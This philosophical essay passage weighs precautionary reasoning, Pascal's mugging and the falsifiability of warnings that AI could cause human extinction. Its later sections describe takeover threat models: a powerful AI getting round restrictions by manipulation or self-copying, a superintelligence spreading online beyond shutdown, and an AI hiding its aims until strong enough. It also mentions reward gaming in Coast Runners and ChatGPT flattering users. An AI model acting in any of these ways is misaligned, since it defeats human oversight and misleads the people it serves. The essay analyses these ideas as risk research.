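The philosopher Steve Clarke makes a similar objection to people who want to halt research on new technologies because it might end in catastrophe. Halting it might also end in catastrophe, for instance if the technology would have stopped an epidemic, so a rule against taking any risk of catastrophe forbids both continuing and halting. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally likely. A defender of precaution can accept Manson's, Sunstein's and Clarke's objections and reply that we should compare the probabilities.

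### Pascal's mugging

Comparing probabilities leads to a different problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and the stranger's number is far larger still. He is almost certainly lying, but multiplying his number by any probability that an ordinary person would think of writing down gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars.

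A much smaller threat also works. Suppose the stranger threatens only the 8 billion people now alive, and we value each life at 5 million dollars. The possible loss is 40 quadrillion dollars, so paying him makes sense if the chance that this would save everyone is above 1 in 8 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance of tossing 53 heads in a row with a fair coin. Most of us would refuse to pay, but few could explain how we know the chance is lower.

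In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with Pascal as the victim and a reward in place of the threat. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to return tomorrow with twice the money in it. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that even if the chance that he is honest is only one in 1,000, Pascal should accept an offer of 2,000 times the money. When Pascal doubts that anyone could pay so much, the mugger claims magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. At one chance in a quadrillion, that is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

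The reply to Pascal's wager does not help much against the mugger. Paying might cause the deaths instead of preventing them, but these possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely. If someone thinks the mugger's story even slightly more likely than its opposite, a large enough threat still gives paying the higher expected value.

One solution is to limit value, so that beyond some point extra deaths or happy days make an outcome no worse or better. If the loss can never exceed a fixed amount, the action threshold can never fall to zero. But it is hard to choose the limit. Someone who wants to refuse the mugger even at one chance in a trillion has to cap the loss at 5 trillion dollars, which at 5 million dollars a life is the value of a million lives. A war that kills 100 million people would then be no worse than one that kills a million. A higher limit avoids this conclusion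 but allows muggers with more modest threats to succeed.

Another reply is to lower the probability as the threat grows, without changing how we value the outcomes. The mugger can name a large number as easily as a small one, so a larger number isn't evidence that he has more power. Suppose we give one chance in a trillion to a threat against 1,000 people, and one in a quadrillion to a threat against a million. The expected loss is a billionth of a life in both cases, or half a cent, so he gains nothing by raising the number. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for lowering the probability in proportion to the number of people threatened. However many people there are, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so we should start by thinking it very unlikely that we are in that position.

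A problem with Hanson's suggestion is that it also applies when the danger is real. An astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for the earth may be able to determine whether 8 billion people live or die. Two independent measurements, each a million times more probable if the asteroid is on course, would be enough to overcome starting odds of 1 in 8 billion. But with Yudkowsky's number, the starting probability is so low that no evidence could overcome it. As Yudkowsky later objected, the victim would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after watching him tear open the sky. The sceptic would then hold the kind of belief that Popper complained of, one that no observation could change.

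### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

People mostly ignore very small probabilities. Lawyers have a maxim for this, *de minimis non curat lex* (the law does not concern itself with trifles). A regulator could adopt a similar rule and disregard any catastrophe with a chance below, say, one in a million, which would exclude the mugger's threat no matter how many people he threatened.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that a rule of this kind has awkward results. Suppose farmers apply to use 1,000 chemicals, each with a one in 2 million chance of causing the same ecological disaster. The regulator approves each chemical on its own. But if the farmers use all of them and the risks are independent, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the cut-off of one in a million. She must therefore reject the set, even though no chemical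 makes another more dangerous. To avoid this, she would have to judge together all the chemicals that anyone will ever propose, which Stefánsson notes is not feasible.

She might instead ignore small *differences* in risk, say those below 100 in a million. Suppose three pesticides carry disaster risks of 200, 260 and 320 in a million, and the riskier the pesticide, the better the harvest. She prefers the second to the first, because the harvest is better and the extra risk of 60 in a million is too small to count. She prefers the third to the second for the same reason. But the third is 120 in a million riskier than the first, so as a precaution she must prefer the first to the third, which makes her preferences circular.

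Critics of Peterson's proof had doubted whether the exact balance it assumes makes sense when people can only describe the evidence as "strong" or "weak". Stefánsson assumes only that some benefit can at least make up for some increase in the risk. He thinks most people accept such trade-offs. His example is AI research, which people who know of the warnings about AI still support for the sake of safer roads and better medical diagnoses. His results don't apply to someone who refuses every such trade-off, but that person would have to reject any benefit that came with even the smallest avoidable increase in the risk of catastrophe.

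The action threshold counts small risks in proportion to their size, so they add up correctly and the preferences aren't circular. But this also lets the mugger win. In practice, a regulator could use a cut-off and check the total risk from time to time, which would catch the combined risk of the 1,000 chemicals well before the last one was approved. That seems tolerable for farm chemicals, where the regulator can stop approving new ones when the total gets too high, but less so where a single approval could cause the disaster.

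### Whether the probabilities for AI are tiny

People who warn that AI may destroy humanity resemble the mugger in asking for something now because of an enormous loss later. Price replies that the probabilities they claim are not tiny. Many of them put the danger at 5 or 10 per cent, which is high enough to justify a precaution without astronomical stakes. Even the 100 billion dollar measure in the earlier table is worth taking if the probability is above 2 per cent.

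This is a good reply to the comparison, but the figures themselves need support. They come from specialists' judgement and from arguments with several steps, each of which needs its own probability. Suppose the catastrophe requires people to build sufficiently powerful systems, some of those systems to pursue aims nobody intended, every safeguard to fail, and the damage to be permanent. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent if each step has a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, but 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10 per cent chance.

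Neither result is close to one in a quadrillion, so Price seems right that this is not Pascal's mugging. To get that low, a sceptic would have to give each of the four steps a chance of less than 1 in 5,000, which would take a good deal of confidence. But the difference between 6 per cent and 1 in 10,000 matters for almost any expensive measure. At 1 in 10,000, even the billion-dollar precaution against a 10 trillion dollar loss isn't worth its cost, although it would be if the loss were 100 trillion.

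A risk can therefore be speculative without being small. Someone might put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent only because she can't rule it out and the figure sounds modest, in which case her estimate is no more informative than the mugger's story. The same estimate deserves weight, even from people who would have chosen a lower figure, if she has evidence for each step. A numerical cut-off can't separate these cases because the number is the same in both, so we have to ask what evidence supports it.

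### How much evidence makes a threat worth considering

Most defenders of the precautionary principle agree that fantasies should not trigger it, but they disagree about how to recognise one, and the answer can settle the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one popular rule with a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and its owners can treat it with an iron compound that is mildly harmful to animals. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The lake's death is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

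| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Elkin's suggested rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is doing nothing. The rule ignores how likely each opinion is to be right. But if the owners decide that the third opinion is not credible and delete its column, the worst result of adding iron improves to −5, and maximin favors treating the lake. So the owners still have to judge which opinions are worth including, even though they never estimate any probabilities.

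The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under strict conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the decision makers must care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes must be in some sense "realistic". David Resnik, another philosopher, asks that a threat be "plausible", which he distinguishes from probable. Scientists can support a threat's plausibility by pointing to precedents or analogies, or by showing that the threat fits with and helps explain what they already know. On his view, a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen.

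Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who has applied the precautionary principle to climate change, argues that a risk must first meet a minimum standard of evidence to count as a "real possibility". Only then should the size of the harm lower the amount of further evidence we demand. By this test, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is a real possibility, but damage to people's health from 5G telephone networks is not, however many people use telephones. To judge such cases, Hopster suggests looking for an understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among good experts and historical precedents.

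This order blocks the mugger, who can offer nothing under any of those headings. It doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is itself doubtful. Suppose a climate model gives the ice sheet an 18 per cent chance of starting to collapse by 2050, but there is only an even chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 9 per cent. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that this makes doubt about the model a reason for less precaution, when it ought to be a reason for more. Hopster answers that multiplying is correct for any one fixed outcome. Doubt about the model might mean that something even worse is possible, but that would be a different outcome with its own evidence.

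Hopster is right to keep the outcomes apart, but the multiplication leaves out the chance of collapse if the model is wrong. If that chance is 10 per cent, the total is half of 18 plus half of 10, or 14 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, the total is 24 per cent. Doubt about a model therefore moves our estimate towards whatever we would have believed without the model, which may be higher or lower, so the doubt is not itself evidence of danger or of safety.

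Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can write a minimum of this kind into the principle. A very low minimum would again be open to Manson's objection, and a high one would exclude the cases of uncertain science that the principle was written for. They conclude that making the principle more precise always makes it less plausible. They are probably right that no single sentence can set a suitable minimum for pesticides, ice sheets and AI. But criminal courts can use a standard as imprecise as "beyond reasonable doubt" because they also have procedures and earlier cases to guide them.

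### The *Pfizer* judgment

A European court had to decide how small or speculative a risk can be and still justify a ban. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned four antibiotics that farmers had been adding to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and that the resistance could pass to humans, making important medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved that this happened with the four banned antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. The company accused the Council of aiming at "zero risk" for political reasons instead of assessing the evidence.

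In its judgment of 11 September 2002 in case T-13/99, the court held that the authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" and did not have to wait for people to come to harm. But it also held that a preventive measure "cannot properly be based on a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and that the risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court reasoned that nobody can prove scientifically that an additive carries no present or future risk, so a government that acted on purely hypothetical risks could ban anything. The same reasoning would apply to any new technology.

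The court also divided the work between scientists and politicians, much as Jeffrey had wanted. Scientists assess the probability and severity of the harm. The public authority decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and judges intervene only if it has made an obvious error or misused its powers. The judgment therefore contains no numerical cut-off. It requires as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows, and leaves the threshold to people accountable to voters.

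Pfizer still lost, even though the official scientific committee had found insufficient evidence that virginiamycin was dangerous and had not advised a ban. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could depart from that advice if it had examined all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, and acted only to protect human health. The judges were satisfied that it had. A critic could fairly object that requiring a minimum of evidence means little if a government can decide the requirement is met after its own experts have found that it is not. But specialist bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the practice, so the Council was hardly relying on conjecture.

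In a parallel case about another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, the Council never asked the committee for an opinion. The court upheld that ban too, because scientists already had evidence about other antibiotics of the same class. It thus allowed evidence about one substance to support a precaution against another, if the two were similar enough. Anyone who warns of a technology that does not exist yet has to argue the same way, from systems people can already examine.

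## The argument that some catastrophes cannot be tested beforehand

The judges in the *Pfizer* case could rely on decades of research into bacteria and antibiotics, but nobody could study a nuclear war in that way. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) wrote that nobody could verify its long-term consequences by experiment, "at least not more than once". He thought people resisted warnings about these consequences partly because the warnings have to rest on theory.

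Extinction is an even harder case, because it would leave no one to compare the outcome with the forecasts. A critic who won't believe in the danger without a confirmed case is asking for evidence that could not exist even if the danger were real.

The historical record has the same gap, because we could not discover in our own past an event that permanently wiped out life on Earth, as Teruji Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas argues that this does not bias our estimates of such risks, although several other authors conclude that it does, much as a survey of people who came home from a war would understate its dangers. Even an unbiased record covers only the dangers that people have lived with, which do not include machines far more capable than humans. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only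 from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

### A hypothesis that may be invisible to science

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked whether theory could replace the missing experiment. They started from Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A school paid for exam results, for example, may teach its pupils little beyond how to pass exams. Their hypothesis, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is that virtually any goal we might specify for an AI, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. An AI designed to maximise the number of smiling humans might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans, and might dismantle much of the Earth for materials.

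Kovarik and his co-authors take no side on whether the hypothesis is true. They call it the "weak" version because it concerns only arbitrarily powerful optimisation. It implies nothing about how powerful an AI would have to be or whether anyone could build one that powerful, so people who expect no disaster in practice can still accept it.

They argue that we should not test the hypothesis by experiment unless we are already confident that it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk there is. They therefore looked for models, simplified worlds that experts could analyse mathematically.

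They explain what a model needs with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. Even if Alice and Bob lack the calculus to work out the rocket's real path, a crude model could show whether Bob's reasoning is sound, as long as it includes the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the rocket's travel time. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for this, however accurate it is otherwise. These conditions can rule out a bad model but cannot show that a model is good enough, because one that met them all could still leave out the Moon's diameter, which also affects whether the rocket hits.

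Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a four-step argument in favour of their hypothesis.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| We cannot specify our values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms | Such ideas must not be basic elements of the model | An agent with two possible actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
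| An AI with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The agent can modify or dismantle virtually everything | Gather Town, a virtual conference site full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills people, who need their surroundings to survive | Some outcome represents human extinction | Coast Runners, a racing game in which the worst outcome is a boat crash |
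| Restrictions fail, because a powerful AI can get round them | At least one way round: other agents to manipulate, copies of itself, restrictions it can physically damage, or effects its designers did not know about | A copy of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. First, somebody must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of chess but a bad model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, outstanding experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They have done this for some variants of poker but could not do it for the real world or a full simulation of it.

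The features listed in the table make a proof harder to obtain. Experts can analyse poker because its rules are fixed and no player can win by dismantling the poker table or hiring the dealer. Each listed feature removes a simplification like these. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that a model with all of them may be too complex to analyse rigorously, and that experiments may require increasingly powerful AI. If so, they write, human extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

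They have not proved that no manageable model exists, and they present their conclusion only as a possibility. That conclusion would be just as much of a problem for someone who claims to have shown that AI is safe. Their conditions apply to a model of the whole argument, and they allow that researchers might split the question into smaller problems and study each with a simpler model. For example, some evidence already exists on the first step of the argument. An AI playing Coast Runners learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, so it pursued the goal it had been given rather than the one its designers intended.

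### Only one try

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* discusses an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which they complain that the book contains no testable theory.

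Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most important test of AI safety methods cannot be run in advance. Developers can try the methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one reason there might be no second chance. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could spread across the internet like a virus, after which nobody could unplug it.

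Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares testing a weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. He may repay the ten dollars because he is honest, or because the sum isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that correctly judges itself too weak to overpower people has no reason to try. Its weakness makes the test safe, but also makes its good behaviour a poor guide to what a stronger AI would do.

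He also draws on the history of spaceflight. NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, after years of planning and with experience from earlier probes. It lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, accumulated during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions exactly. The means of correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates.

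Yudkowsky accepts that experiments on weaker AIs teach us something, though some critics read him as denying it. He says that the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without earlier experience, but he claims that we will not learn enough. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, agrees that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks people can change that chance substantially by studying weaker AIs, using them for safety research, and strengthening the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems and how closely these resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has not explained why it would help so little.

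Marks seems right that their disagreement is one of degree, and the spaceflight examples cannot settle it. Viking 1's engineers could not have rehearsed its landing on Mars, yet it worked there for six years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky would reply that the engineers understood their lander far better than anyone understands current AI, and few researchers would dispute that.

If a method's success on weak AIs is little evidence that it will work on strong ones, its failure on weak AIs is also little evidence that it will fail on strong ones. The first-try argument therefore weakens a developer's claim to have shown that a system is safe, much as Rudner wanted strong evidence before accepting that a drug contained no poison. But Yudkowsky and Soares need other premises to show that the system is deadly. Lawfare's review of their book names three questions that they do not, and perhaps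 cannot, conclusively settle: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

### Why no alarm may sound

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will tell everyone when to act, so people cannot count on one to replace a decisive test that nobody can run. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) He begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors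 who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky concludes that the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expects many warning signs from AI but none that works like a fire alarm, because people can always explain a sign away. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought.

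Experts may not see the event coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. These cases are memorable because the forecasts were so wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "decades" when the event was decades away, but argues that the two situations look alike to people at the time.

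The case against waiting for agreement is good, but it doesn't rule out looking for evidence, since a disputed sign can still change a careful person's estimate. Yudkowsky relied on this himself when he questioned a panel of AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He thought that anyone who knew what would be impossible in ten years should have had easier two-year predictions ready.

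### Uncertainty is not safety

The economist Tyler Cowen argued that we should "take the plunge" with AI because we cannot foresee the future. Nobody predicted what the printing press would lead to, he wrote, and extinction through AI is a "distant possibility" like every other future we might imagine. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, objects that this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what its crew wanted, but few of us would conclude that we were safe.

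Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument. One is to count possible outcomes, so that if extinction is one of a hundred, it has a 1 per cent chance. But then we could make the starship safer by inventing more stories about why it had come. Another is to look at history, where none of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and he says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. If we use inventions as the reference class (the set of past cases from which we estimate a frequency), the risk is about 0 per cent, and if we use new species, it is about 100 per cent. We would need a further argument to choose between them.

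Cowen has a better point than the one Alexander attacks. Cowen says that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. That is a reason to discount a vivid story of doom, but we can't tell from it how much to discount the story, and it isn't evidence that the outcome will be good.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says that we should give a statement a probability of 50 per cent if we know nothing about it. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone immortal" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a 50 per cent chance, because at most one of them can be true. Ignorance alone supports neither a low figure nor a high one. (Alexander's estimate for extinction, 33 per cent, comes from thinking about the question at length and not from this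 rule.)

### What missing signs can tell us

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, lets us calculate how much a missing sign should change a belief. Suppose we give a theory of catastrophe a 10 per cent chance of being true. By a certain date, some early sign has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the theory is true, and a 20 per cent chance of appearing for some other reason if it is false.

The chance that the theory is true and no sign appears is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The chance that it is false and no sign appears is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the date passes without a sign, the probability of the theory becomes

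0.05 / (0.05 + 0.72) ≈ 6.5 per cent.

If the sign does appear, the probability becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18) ≈ 22 per cent.

The table compares this theory with three others, all starting at 10 per cent.

| Chance of a sign if the theory is true | Chance of a sign if it is false | Belief after no sign | Belief after a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
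| 5% | 20% | 11.7% | 2.7% |

The more likely a theory makes an early sign, the more the sign's appearance supports the theory and the more its absence counts against it. If the sign is equally likely whether or not the theory is true, neither result is evidence. A theory that implies nothing about early signs therefore can't be refuted by their absence or supported by their presence. Someone who holds such a theory can fairly reject the complaint that no signs have appeared, but can't then cite the next alarming incident as confirmation.

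Someone might believe that a dangerous AI would hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Good behaviour slightly supports that view, but open misbehaviour by weak AIs counts against it. If a believer treats good behaviour as concealment and bad behaviour as proof, he is changing what his view predicts to fit whatever he sees. This violates Bayes' rule, because if seeing a sign would raise a probability, not seeing it must lower it.

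*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that the leading theories about AI fit the record so far equally well, so people keep the beliefs they started with. The same event may even increase their disagreement. If an AI finds many unknown security flaws, one person might conclude that its abilities are growing faster than our control over it, and another that the scare will lead to regulation in time. The essay contrasts this with asteroids, where routine observations of an orbit bring all reasonable estimates together long before any impact.

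The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. If a theory gives AI a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity in each decade, the chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 1 in 30,000, so survival would be overwhelming evidence against the theory. The claim is true only of theories that don't imply when the disaster will come, or that concern a kind of AI nobody has built.

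When a theory predicts a catastrophe that cannot be tested beforehand, a critic cannot conclude that it is false just because there is no test. But the lack of a test doesn't support the theory either, so someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true has no reason to change that estimate. Raising it to 90 per cent would take evidence that is 81 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false.

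### Whether theory can supply the confidence

Theory can justify great confidence in predictions of an event nobody has seen. If astronomers found an object the size of the Moon on a collision course with the Earth, they would be almost certain that it would kill us all. They have tested the laws of motion on many other objects, and only a few quantities, such as the object's mass and speed, determine the result. The Mars Observer obeyed the same laws, but it failed because of a small leak in a complicated machine, and nobody had predicted the leak from theory.

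AI looks more like the Mars Observer than like the asteroid. Yudkowsky argues that we understand AI too poorly to be confident of controlling it, but this should also limit anyone's confidence in a detailed theory of what a superintelligence would do. He can reply that failure is easier to predict than success, since we can expect trouble from a new design that its builders don't understand without knowing which part will break. The record of past engineering projects supports this reply and gives us good reason to expect safety methods to fail on the first try. But people survived those past failures and investigated them, so the record doesn't support the further claim that this failure would kill everyone.

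Theoretical arguments can gain support piece by piece. Before launching the rocket to the Moon, Alice and Bob can watch the sky for a few nights to see whether the Moon moves, and time the rocket on a short flight. Researchers can likewise check in weak AIs whether badly specified goals lead to disruption, and whether the systems find ways around restrictions. Each result should raise or lower the probability of one step in the argument. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about whether those results still hold for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

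## The demand that confident warnings make earlier predictions

The last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns machines that nobody has built, but an earlier step concerns how training gives an AI its motives, and companies already train AIs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory of training should imply something about the AIs we already have. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

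The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a large financial interest in their critics being wrong. They open their essay by noting that critics expect this work to destroy the world. When readers raised the conflict of interest on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett answered that he had publicly doubted the warnings since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He accepted that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from the opposite ones. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares work for an institute that depends on donors who fear AI. Yudkowsky's own comment was about a gift intended partly to leave him free to change his mind, and did not address the demand for predictions. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show which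 side is right.

Barnett had made a broader version of the demand before the essay. He wrote that if someone's model of the world supports near-certainty about how things will end, it should also support novel predictions about the period before the end, so that other people can judge the model. The predictions need to be novel because one that everyone else also makes gives us no reason to prefer one theory over another.

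Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis without specifying when the test has to be possible, so a dated warning about 2100 might satisfy him. Tyler Cowen has asked people who expect disaster to publish formal models and disclose their market positions. A published model would help even without new data, because critics could attack its assumptions one at a time. A market position is less informative, because although someone who expects share prices to fall before a disaster can profit by betting against them, someone who expects everyone to die suddenly would have no use for the winnings. Barnett's version of the demand is the hardest to evade, since it concerns what the theory implies rather than how its supporters invest.

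### Two theories of training

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure. They expect something similar from gradient descent, in which developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its score. They write that the resulting preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match our own.

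Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which doesn't store what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child's learning than like evolution. Because people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it, Barnett and colleagues think we do get what we train for.

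A writer who signs as S.K. objected in a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong that this is false of extramarital sex, which people have kept having in cultures that condemn it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the claim about control, arguing that developers can in principle adjust every number, but do it through a simple scoring formula and a standard rule for updating them, both of which would easily fit into a genome. If so, access to all the numbers doesn't give developers fine control over the motives that result.

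Both theories have trouble meeting the demand for earlier predictions. "You get what you train for" fits almost any behaviour if we are allowed to work out afterwards what the training really rewarded. For example, after one update ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively. S.K. says that this broke OpenAI's written rules for the model, and that flattery earned the model approval from users. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that OpenAI didn't get what it wanted, and Barnett and his co-authors can say that the model learned what it was rewarded for. Both can be true, so the episode doesn't favour either theory. Before anyone has used a model, Barnett's side would need to examine its training data and scoring rules and predict how it will behave in situations that the training didn't cover.

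Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's preferences are practically unpredictable can be tested, though it may seem to excuse them from making predictions, because it implies that other people's predictions will fail. If researchers learned to forecast each new model's odd habits from a description of its training, this would count heavily against the theory. If they kept being surprised, this would support the theory's claim about unpredictability, but not its claim that everyone will die.

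### Whether the end is easier to predict than the way there

Barnett reports that Yudkowsky answered the charge by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. This is sometimes true. An amateur playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. Nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

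Barnett calls the reply a cop-out. He accepts that some endpoints are easy to predict, such as the stable state a chemical reaction settles into, but says we have strong evidence and theory about where things settle in those cases. He also thinks the chess comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that humanity and AI are two players, that one can gain only if the other loses, and that the AI wants to win.

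The examples also come with earlier predictions. We are confident about the chess program because it has beaten many people before, and an amateur who plays it will usually fall behind in pieces long before checkmate. We know the atom's half-life because physicists have watched other atoms of the same kind, about half of which decayed within a minute. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it will be in the sky next week, even though she may know nothing about its colour. It is fair to ask for predictions that depend on the theory, but not to ask her about the colour or to ask Yudkowsky which company will be worth most in 2030.

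A defender of confident warnings can say that the signs that would separate pessimists from optimists may come too late. A pessimist might expect an AI that does office work well and harmlessly to arrive some years before a deadly one. But optimists expect the harmless AI too, so its arrival would persuade nobody. This position is coherent and may be true, but someone who holds it can't base their confidence on the harmless AI either, and has to explain what else supports it.

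### Falsifiable compared with what?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that whether a theory is falsifiable depends on which rival we compare it with. Suppose a dog is sitting in a burning room. One person predicts that the fire will grow and kill the dog, a second that the fire will go out, and a third that it will grow but somehow leave the dog unharmed. As the room gets hotter, the evidence increasingly favors the first prediction over the second. It can't favor the first over the third until the dog dies or survives, because both predict the same events before then.

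Kokotajlo thinks that people who warned about AI were in the first person's position. They expected general-purpose AI to arrive within decades and act as a unified agent, when most people thought it impossible in their lifetimes or expected it to be more like a tool. Many of those people have since accepted that such systems are coming, but expect them to be safe. If they now expect us to observe all the same things before the end as the pessimists do, their view is no more falsifiable than the pessimists' view.

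One objection is that falsifiability in Popper's sense applies to a single theory, so an open-ended warning is unfalsifiable whatever the rival theories are. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who believes such a warning must think there is some chance it will come true tomorrow, so every day it doesn't come true counts slightly against it. He is right only about believers who say how the chance is spread over time.

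Another objection is that an observation can fit two theories but support one more than the other. If the sky turns out to be blue, that supports a theory on which it must be blue much more than a theory on which it may be blue or green. Comparing rival theories therefore requires asking how definite each one's predictions were beforehand, as well as whether each fits the result.

A third objection concerns people who have grown more pessimistic over the years. If they did so because of what they observed, then by Bayes' rule different observations would have reassured them, and they should be able to say which. If new arguments changed their minds, they should be able to say which arguments.

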